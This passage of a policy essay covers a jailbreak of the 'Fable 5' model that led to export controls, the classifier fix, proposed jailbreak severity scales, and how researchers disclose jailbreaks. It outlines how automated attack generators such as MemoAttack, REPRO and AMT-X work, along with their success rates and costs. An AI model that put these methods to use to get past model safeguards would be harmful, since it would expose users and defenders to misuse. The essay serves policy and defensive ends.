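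Moussouris is well qualified to judge. She created the Pentagon's first bug bounty program and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she was campaigning against the controls. An unnamed source said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", which does not address anything she wrote about the report.

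Her description and the government's alarm are easier to reconcile than either side suggested. Kahn (2026) notes in a June 15 article that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws. The test scripts also have two uses, because a script that checks a repair by attacking the program before and after also demonstrates the attack. Security teams routinely write such "proofs of concept", but people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centered on them (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

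The disagreement is about how far the technique could have gone. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were unexceptional. But the researchers used known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so their experiment was unlikely to reveal an ability that only Fable 5 had. The same approach on harder code might have found flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic may be right that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its published comparison does not settle the point. The NSA's conclusion was broader than anything Moussouris describes. Without the agency's reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether it had better evidence or read more into the same report.

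Nearly 150 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. It argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so the letter provides useful evidence about what other AI models can do but little about this jailbreak.

### The price of the fix

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

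The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it had already made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks.

Even a small increase in false positives could affect a lot of people, because debugging is much more common than attacks. If one coding request in 10,000 uses the technique, and the classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging an extra 1% of the others, it would stop about 100 more harmless requests for every attack it stops. These rates are hypothetical, but the harmless requests would far outnumber the attacks at any plausible rates.

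When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that this leaves defenders with a weaker model for their daily work, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. The blocks can reach well beyond code. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that its writer was switched to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks.

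Opus 4.8, the fallback model, was one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so someone who repeated the Amazon experiment today might get much the same help from it unless its own safeguards intervened. The new classifier reduces the danger only if the technique would also have worked on flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot, and Anthropic denies that anyone had shown this. By the company's own account, then, the fix burdens defenders to protect against a minor problem. Its clearest benefit may have been that it helped end the export controls.

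Before the fix, Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully repair the behavior and that any attempt would only make the model less useful for defense. The first prediction looks too strong now that the classifier stops nearly all uses of the technique. The fix did make the model less useful for defense, as Moussouris predicted, but nobody outside Anthropic knows by how much.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

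When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic argued that the industry needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It had begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July Anthropic published a fuller draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is the jailbreak's uplift over the tools and information attackers already have.
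- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a novice, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the user must be with language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the few working results out of many still supplies the expertise.

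The four scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Addition looks like an odd way to combine these things, since the expected harm from an attack is more like its damage multiplied by its likelihood. It makes more sense on an exponential scale. If each point multiplies the risk by some factor *k*, then

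risk is proportional to *k*^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

and adding the scores amounts to multiplying the risks. Anthropic claims nothing so exact and calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit". The formula also goes wrong when a jailbreak offers an attacker nothing new, because a zero for capability gain would leave the other three scores standing. The draft deals with this separately. A zero on that axis ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 however famous or easy to use it is.

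Reviewers can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other findings. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. An attack on a website's database that common tutorials teach is CJS-0.

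If Anthropic is right that weaker, widely available models could do everything in the Amazon report, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would score zero for capability gain and rate CJS-0. Officials who thought it could expose harder flaws would score it higher on that axis, and then the other three axes would count too. In June, the scale would have narrowed the argument to what Fable 5 could find with this technique that other models could not. Both sides could have tested that, but the scale alone would not have resolved the argument.

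### How a rating changes over time

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used piece of logging software. In its example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can, so the capability gain and the severity are both high. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero and the rating drops to CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

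A rating therefore needs a date, and one from June may be too high by December if freely available models have caught up. A lower rating means that the jailbreak adds less to what attackers can already do, not that attackers have become less dangerous. Defenders have had years to install the fix for Log4Shell, but if attackers' tools improve faster than defenders can repair their systems, each new jailbreak could score lower even as the overall danger grows, just as the many free alternatives to CyberStrikeAI made any single tool matter less.

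Publishing a jailbreak raises its severity rating. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works for many kinds of cyberattack but takes days of skilled prompting, and tells only the developer. The rating would rise if someone else later published a description of it, and then a free tool that carries it out with one command.

| Axis | Confidential | Description published | Easy tool published |
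|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | High |
| Breadth | Wide | Wide | Wide |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | Low | High |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full score | Full score |

The description raises only discoverability. Ease of weaponization is graded as if the attacker already has the technique, so it stays low until the tool removes the need for skilled prompting. The other two axes don't change, because the jailbroken model can do the same things as before. Breadth might rise, however, if the tool were an attack generator that could adapt the technique to tasks on which the original version failed. Whether the jailbreak moves up a level depends on how close it already was to the next one.

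Reviewers would have to leave the new tool out of the comparison when they score capability gain. The sensible baseline is what attackers could do without this jailbreak. If reviewers counted the tool, its release would make the jailbroken model's abilities "widely available" and reduce the gain to zero, so a leak would lower the jailbreak's rating from critical to informational.

The Amazon technique went through the first of these two steps. By June 15, Moussouris and several journalists had described it publicly, two weeks before Anthropic announced a fix. The disclosure probably did little harm, since Fable 5 was offline at the time and other models could apparently do the same work.

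### The Center for a New American Security's axes

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its own proposal, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The proposal also has four axes, but they divide the subject differently.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Nearest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth |
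| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting content is, and whether attackers could already get it | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability and, in part, ease of weaponization |

Depth is the most useful addition. A jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer is much less serious than one that keeps an agent working on a break-in for hours. The CJS scale might capture some of this difference as breadth, since a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack, but a reviewer could easily miss it. Depth can also increase after the first report, which can quickly make the initial rating out of date. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a single-exchange jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended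 it to longer agent tasks within days.

In the example of the published tool, diffusion would rise when the description was released and again when the tool was. CNAS's version therefore reflects both releases, but unlike the CJS scale, it does not show that they removed different obstacles. CNAS's universality axis covers more than the CJS scale's breadth, because it includes jailbreaks that also work for requests about other subjects, such as biological weapons. The CJS scale is only for cybersecurity.

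CNAS uses its axes to choose a response rather than to calculate a score. The responses range from patching the jailbreak, through broader safeguard changes and identity checks, to cutting off public access. CNAS also assigns the grading to the government. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, and run it on other companies' models before assessing it. Running the jailbreak on other companies' models would have independently tested Anthropic's main claim in June.

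### Developers grading themselves

Anthropic has an interest in how its scale rates cases like the Amazon report. The comparison it ran on its own model would give a CJS-0 rating to a finding that took its newest products off the market. The comparison may be accurate, but a company with that interest has good reason to pick easy test cases. The rule against lowering a score does little to prevent bias, because a biased reviewer would set the score too low in the first place.

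Resilient Cyber compares AI developers owning the scale to software vendors scoring their own security flaws. It would prefer to merge the work into a project that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project. People from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members too, so moving the work to OWASP would dilute the developers' influence without removing it. The current drafting group is also somewhat mixed, since it includes Amazon, whose researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak.

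Having the government grade severity would not guarantee neutrality. When the administration imposed the controls, it was already in a long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. A rating from either side would be more credible if a third party could rerun the tests behind it.

Even an impartial grader would face the problems of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale that security teams have used for software flaws for nearly two decades. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines and eventually replaced that policy because the scores did not reflect whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or how much the affected system mattered. The CJS axes omit the same kind of context. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot would get the same score as the same jailbreak of an agent that can change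 a company's live systems, although the second could do far more damage.

Competing scales can also rate the same jailbreak very differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of its score on the shares of AI vendors and models on which a jailbreak works, so a technique that works on every model tested gets at least 4 out of 10, however trivial the result. On the CJS scale, evidence that widely available models will do the same thing can reduce the rating to zero. 0DIN measures how general a weakness is, while Anthropic measures how much it adds to an attacker's options. Both are useful, but a company or an official could cite whichever rating made a finding look better or worse.

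Anthropic called the July version of its scale an early draft and asked for criticism. It also opened a program for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The announcements dated July 30 to December 2 on Anthropic's *Security* page include misuse reports and an account of its own models' security incidents, but no revised scale, so the July draft appears to be the latest version.

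## How researchers report and publish what their tools find

Anthropic set up its reporting program for Fable 5 jailbreaks only after its dispute with the US government. Most people who build attack generators have no arrangement with the companies whose models they attack, so they decide for themselves whom to tell and what to publish. Four papers from 2026 reflect different decisions, although each describes a similar black-box attack generator that writes readable jailbreaks, learns from the replies and tries again.

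### What four papers released

In *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present MemoAttack, which stores attack patterns that worked and drops those that stop working. It succeeded on 93% to 97% of test requests to three Chinese models. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe a generator of the same name that creates new attacks from old ones. They report success on every test request to 36 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure is probably too high, because the AI judge that scored the results also guided the search, which stopped as soon as the judge accepted a reply.

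*AMT-X* leads the target through a conversation in planned stages. In repeated runs against six models, it got at least partly usable harmful content in 98% to 100% of attacks and complete instructions in 67% to 79%. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) built a generator whose library of tactics grows from one run to the next. It succeeded on about 60% of test requests to GPT-5.5, even with an added safety prompt.

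| Paper and tool | Code | Attack library | Transcripts | Developers told first? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MemoAttack | Public | Not stated | Left out of the paper | Not reported | None |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, REPRO | Public | Public, with starting prompts | Some traces; full set of attacks withheld | No | Techniques and test requests already public; full set of attacks withheld |
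| *AMT-X* | Public | Not as a separate collection | Withheld | No, except about specific flaws in live services | Techniques already public; only aggregate results |
| Rahman and colleagues, ATTCK-R | Public | Public | Harmful content redacted | Not reported | None |

Researchers sometimes tell developers without mentioning it in print, so "not reported" does not mean that nobody did.

All four teams published code, but two recommended more caution than they appear to have practiced. Zhang and colleagues write that researchers should control access to attack logs and memory records, and should tell affected companies before widely publicizing flaws in deployed systems, but they do not report telling the companies behind the three models they broke. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled facilities where researchers could test leading models under access restrictions, instead of relying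 on wide distribution of offensive tools, but they put their own code and tactic library on a public GitHub page.

An attack generator's accumulated memory can matter more than its code. When Zhang and colleagues removed MemoAttack's memory, its success rate on Qwen3.5 fell from 93% to 72%. Someone who downloaded the program with an empty memory would have to run queries to fill it, while someone who received a filled one could start near the higher rate. The paper links to the code but doesn't say whether the download includes a filled memory, so readers can't tell how much the release would help an attacker.

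Alotaibi and Ahmed withheld their full set of attacks, but this protects little, because their program can produce another set, and they suggest that users generate their own. The program runs on one consumer graphics card with a small open-weight model as the attacker, and it needed a median of 24 queries to the target across the 211 test requests for which they kept query records. They offer the withheld attacks to any developer whose model they tested, but a developer would have to learn about the paper before it could ask.

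### Do combinations of known techniques need advance notice?

*AMT-X* and *REPRO* justify publishing without first notifying developers mainly by arguing that their tools combine techniques already in print. This argument is reasonable for a paper that only measures how well old attacks work. Developers have presumably read the same literature and would learn little from a warning that their models are still vulnerable to it. Claudini's researchers made a related argument for releasing everything, saying they saw no step change in the strength of their attacks.

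But a combination of known strategies can still be new. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that REPRO often found combinations absent from its starting library, and that these created weaknesses "difficult to anticipate from the component strategies alone". They say they intend to notify companies when future work finds previously unreported attack structures, although by their own description this work had already found some.

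Their experiments give a rough idea of how much combining attacks helped. Without the step that merges attacks, success fell from 100% to 90% of 50 requests on GPT-4o-mini and from 98% to 90% on Llama 3.3 70B. The test used one run per setting, and neither drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most requests therefore did not need merged attacks, which supports the case for publishing without notice, but perhaps one in ten did.

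The figures from *AMT-X* are harder to interpret. Some harmful content got through in 29% of attacks when the researchers stopped the generator after its first main stage, in 36% when they stopped it after the second, and in 98% when they allowed a third. They ran only 42 attacks in each setting. The third stage also added techniques that the first two lacked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the sequence from that of the extra techniques.

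The best evidence against the argument comes from people who looked for universal jailbreaks, which are among the most serious things a red-teamer can find. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

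Alotaibi and Ahmed also argue that they revealed no behavior the companies didn't already know about, because developers constantly test their models on the same public lists of harmful requests. This argument confuses the request with the attack, since a developer may know that its model should refuse a request without knowing which disguise gets the model to answer it.

Software researchers normally tell a vendor privately about a flaw in its product, even when the type of flaw is familiar, because the vendor may not know that the product has it. They would do so, for example, for a web form that lets an attacker slip in database commands, a flaw programmers have understood for decades. The AMT-X team followed this practice for part of its work. It had earlier found specific flaws in live services, and it told the providers, confirmed the repairs before publishing and left out the providers'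 names. The same reasoning would favor notifying the developer whenever a paper names a current model and supplies a program that breaks it.

### Where software disclosure fits jailbreaks badly

In ordinary software, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, with instructions for reproducing it. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch and agrees on a publication date with the researcher. The period of secrecy before that date is called an embargo. If several vendors use the same faulty code, a coordinator can bring them together. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988. When the embargo ends, customers get the patch and a public notice explaining why they need it.

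This process works best when the flaw appears every time, belongs to one vendor and disappears once customers install the patch. Jailbreaks often meet none of these conditions.

A jailbreak may work only some of the time, so a developer can test a genuine one and see nothing wrong. If it works on 20% of independent attempts, three attempts will all fail about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51), and ten will all fail about 11% of the time. A useful report therefore has to include the number of attempts, the number that succeeded and exactly what the researcher tested. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need the model version, the way the user reached it and the user's location, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

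A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models. A company that receives a report does not normally pass it to others, according to Longpre and colleagues, so the researcher has to find every affected developer and fill in a different form for each. Even developers who are told at the same time may publish at different times. In July 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular regarded this as a single issue, but the public learned of it in stages and Google disclosed last. That case involved accidents during testing. Staggered disclosure of a shared jailbreak could be worse, because the first company to publish would alert attackers to a weakness that the others might not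 have fixed.

Finally, there may be no complete fix. Developers often have to choose between a narrow fix that attackers can work around and a broad one that also blocks more harmless requests, as Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 does.

The UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre raised several of these problems in *From bugs to bypasses* in September 2025. They supported public reporting programs but left open how to fix reported weaknesses, handle attacks that transfer between models, and judge severity without knowing where a company will use the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

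Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, answers some of these questions in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026. It generally treats a universal jailbreak like a security flaw. It tells the developer first and usually publishes within 60 days, though it can agree to wait longer if the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers if it thinks the attack will transfer to their systems. For most other unwanted behavior, it decides case by case, based partly on whether anyone can fix the problem soon and whether publicity would help customers more than attackers.

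Transluce's policy does not fully solve the problem of incomplete fixes. Transluce defines a security flaw as one with a specific, feasible repair, but its examples include universal jailbreaks, many of which have no such repair. The 60-day limit may matter more than the definition, because it gives researchers a date to work toward even if the developer never finishes a fix. Transluce can also withhold dangerous details permanently, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch.

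### When the finding is a generator

An attack generator makes disclosure harder still, because a developer can block every attack in a report and remain vulnerable to the next batch. A list of successful prompts therefore leaves out the most important part of the finding. A better report would include the program, a sample of its attacks, and how many attempts it needed.

After making changes, the developer could run the generator again instead of replaying the old prompts. The generator would usually still find attacks that work, but it would need more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the generator needs 1/*p* attempts on average. A fix that cut *p* from 4% to 0.4% would raise the average from 25 attempts to 250, giving a company that monitors accounts far more chances to catch an attacker.

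Transluce sometimes holds back part of a set of attack strings, even from public examples, so that it can later check whether a fix worked. Holding back some of a generator's attacks would also be useful, since a developer may train its model on every attack it receives. But this sample would come from the old version of the generator, so it could miss attacks that the generator would find by adapting to the fix.

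Some generators also improve with use. When Zhang and colleagues ran MemoAttack on 400 requests to Qwen3.5, the average number of attempts per request fell from about 20 in the first 50 requests to about 11 in the last 50. A developer that tested its defenses against the version a researcher sent would face a stronger attacker if someone else ran the program for another few months. So an embargo on a generator can at best give the developer a fair chance to train against the tool and decide what else to change, but it can't ensure that the problem is solved by the time the embargo ends.

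### Where an outsider can send a jailbreak

Researchers who want to report a jailbreak to the company concerned may struggle to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programs that pay for successful jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company then grades the submission by criteria the researcher cannot see.

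The agreements have no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may tell another company that the same jailbreak works on that company's model. A participant who followed the strictest reading would leave the other company's users exposed.

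These agreements are stricter than the terms for ordinary security reports. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's vulnerability programs, allow some form of public disclosure. Those programs are probably separate from the ones covered by these agreements, so a researcher may be able to publish a leak of customer data after Anthropic fixes it, but not a weapons-related jailbreak submitted for a bounty.

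Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it once the timing is coordinated with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that cyber jailbreaks get better terms than biological ones because of pressure from the Fable 5 shutdown, rather than a difference in danger. The timing supports them. But safety also justifies some difference, because a published recipe for a weapon remains dangerous after the company fixes the model that produced it. That would justify keeping the harmful replies secret forever, but not the fact that someone found a jailbreak or how long the company took to fix it.

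According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programs they have. Google tells people to use the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither includes a place to describe how a jailbreak works or any assurance of a response. SpaceXAI sends people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

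An established organization does somewhat better. Gleave says that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. Both writers find jailbreaks themselves, which gives them an interest in better channels but also first-hand knowledge of what happens to reports.

### Why companies limit these channels

Google says disclosure programs are not the right way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may be able to block one class quickly but need years to reduce the model's general susceptibility. A long repair is a reason to agree on a longer embargo or publish less detail, but a weak reason to refuse the report,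 particularly when the jailbreak is universal.

Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability program, while sending harmful content to separate channels, according to Longpre and colleagues. A prompt injection that steals a user's email can therefore count as a security flaw, even though it too may have no permanent fix. The distinction seems to depend more on who gets hurt and which team handles the problem than on how hard it is to fix.

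The volume of reports gives companies a better reason for caution. The British agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work. A generator such as REPRO can produce successful jailbreaks continuously, and if a company paid for each one, people would have an incentive to send thousands of near-copies. A company could reasonably refuse to pay for duplicates, require evidence of serious harm, and treat all of one generator's output as a single finding. It would need published criteria to do this fairly. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a start, though it covers only cybersecurity.

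Nondisclosure agreements also have a legitimate purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak early could help someone do serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let the agreements cover full prompts and harmful replies. They want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected companies. Moussouris, who also built Microsoft's first bug bounty program, objects more broadly. She asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its own faults, especially when the company may not pay.

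Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from acknowledging reports, since a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it after criticism. This is decent evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that it or any other company has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

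Restrictive channels can also push findings into the open. Longpre and colleagues note that many people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and attribute this partly to reporting channels that are hard to find. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent and that everyone else had no responsible way to report. A company that demands permanent silence may therefore keep fewer findings private than one that asks researchers to wait 60 days.

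### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearinghouse

Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared reporting systems and better protection for outside researchers in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A group that includes both of them has since built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for sending one report to several recipients. The reporter answers a few questions about the type of problem and then fills in only the relevant details. Only six fields are compulsory, compared with as many as 20 on one of the existing forms surveyed. The tool produces a standard report that other organizations' software can read. The reporter can send it to developers, coordinators and incident databases, or download it and handle the rest alone.

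Researchers can report a flaw to CERT/CC. Its experts review the report and, where they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give the flaw a CVE number so that businesses using an affected model can find it in the CVE catalog.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when its makers released it on July 1, 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called it early-stage and dependent on companies' cooperation. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that does not commit their companies to act on the reports they receive. A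 better form will not change how Google handles jailbreak reports if the company continues to direct them to its feedback buttons.

Large developers also have a private channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about weaknesses and fixes. In principle, a jailbreak reported to Anthropic could reach OpenAI this way without further effort from the researcher, but the researcher could not tell whether it had. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Until it does, outsiders cannot count on a warning to one company reaching the others.

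They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modeled on CERT/CC, which would:

- accept jailbreaks all year from users and researchers whose identity it had checked
- grade them by one public standard, with help from outside specialists
- notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo
- help researchers publish afterward, pay them from a fund that companies support, and report how long each company took to fix its models

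Nobody has built this clearinghouse yet. The closest proposal is probably SAFE, a system drafted by NVIDIA and the Open Secure AI Alliance for sharing reports of security incidents involving AI agents. Mboizi (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*, describes it as a proposal for reporting and analyzing breaches. SAFE would therefore be used mostly after something goes wrong, while a clearinghouse would try to get a jailbreak fixed before anything does.

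A clearinghouse would handle the problem of multiple developers better than any existing channel. The Irregular case suggests that it should also set a common publication date, since four companies that were told at the same time did not disclose together. The main danger is that it would hold a collection of unpatched universal jailbreaks, which criminals and governments would want to steal. It could reduce the risk by deleting harmful replies and storing only what companies need to reproduce an attack. Funding from the companies could also bias its grading, though less than the current practice of letting each company grade reports about its own models.

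### Do embargoes still help when AI can rediscover flaws?

All these proposals assume that an embargo keeps a flaw away from attackers while developers repair it. In 2026 some maintainers of open-source software began to doubt this. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) describes how language models find flaws faster than any human team could, giving maintainers a growing workload. When one person finds a flaw with AI, someone else using AI may find the same flaw a day later.

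Jeremy Stanley, who helps maintain several projects, wrote on a security mailing list on April 28 that he was tempted to assume anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also worried that AI companies train their models on users' prompts, so a confidential report pasted into a chatbot might later help another user find the same flaw.

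Dahlman (2026) defended embargoes in a reply the same day, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. The list allows at most 14 days of secrecy, which he considered far too short for a prompt to end up in a new model. He also distinguished between a flaw that a small model finds on a home computer and one that Anthropic finds by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing. He argued that dropping embargoes would not reduce anyone's workload. AI has sped up finding flaws more than writing secure repairs, so maintainers would face the same repairs with more emergencies.

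Others seem to have sided with Stanley. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message sent to the same list three weeks later, Coopersmith (2026) pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs that handle internet addresses. Some organizations are keeping embargoes but shortening them. Anthropic will cut its deadline for serious flaws that Claude finds in other people's software from 90 days to 30, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*.

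A simple model shows what is at stake. If other people find the same flaw at a steady average rate of *r* times a day, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* days is

e^(−*rt*)

The rates below are illustrative.

| Average time until someone else finds it | Still secret after 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 14% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| Two months | 79% | 61% | 22% |
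| Two years | 98% | 96% | 88% |

If someone else would find a flaw within about two months, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 makes it much less likely that they find it before publication. A flaw that would take years to find will probably stay secret through a long embargo. The table understates the value of an embargo in one respect, because publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once, while a single rediscovery does not. The second finder may be another honest researcher, or an attacker who keeps it quiet.

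Dahlman's distinction about cost applies well to attack generators. REPRO needs a consumer graphics card and usually a few dozen queries, so other people could probably find similar jailbreaks within days. GPT-Red cost far more to build, but another group independently found its most striking attack at about the same time. High cost may therefore be a less reliable sign that an attack will stay secret than Dahlman suggests, at least when many researchers are working on the same problem.

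When a jailbreak is easy to rediscover, attackers may already have it, so researchers have more reason to tell the developer quickly and less reason to stay silent for long afterward. The developer of a hosted model can often respond within days or weeks, so a short embargo may be enough for such a jailbreak.

Jailbreak research also reverses Stanley's worry about leaked prompts, because anyone who tests an attack on a hosted model has already sent it to the company that runs the model. The successful prompts from REPRO's tests on commercial models may still be in the developers' logs, but nobody has a particular reason to look for them among so many ordinary conversations. A short message listing the dates and accounts involved would have let the developers find them without helping attackers.
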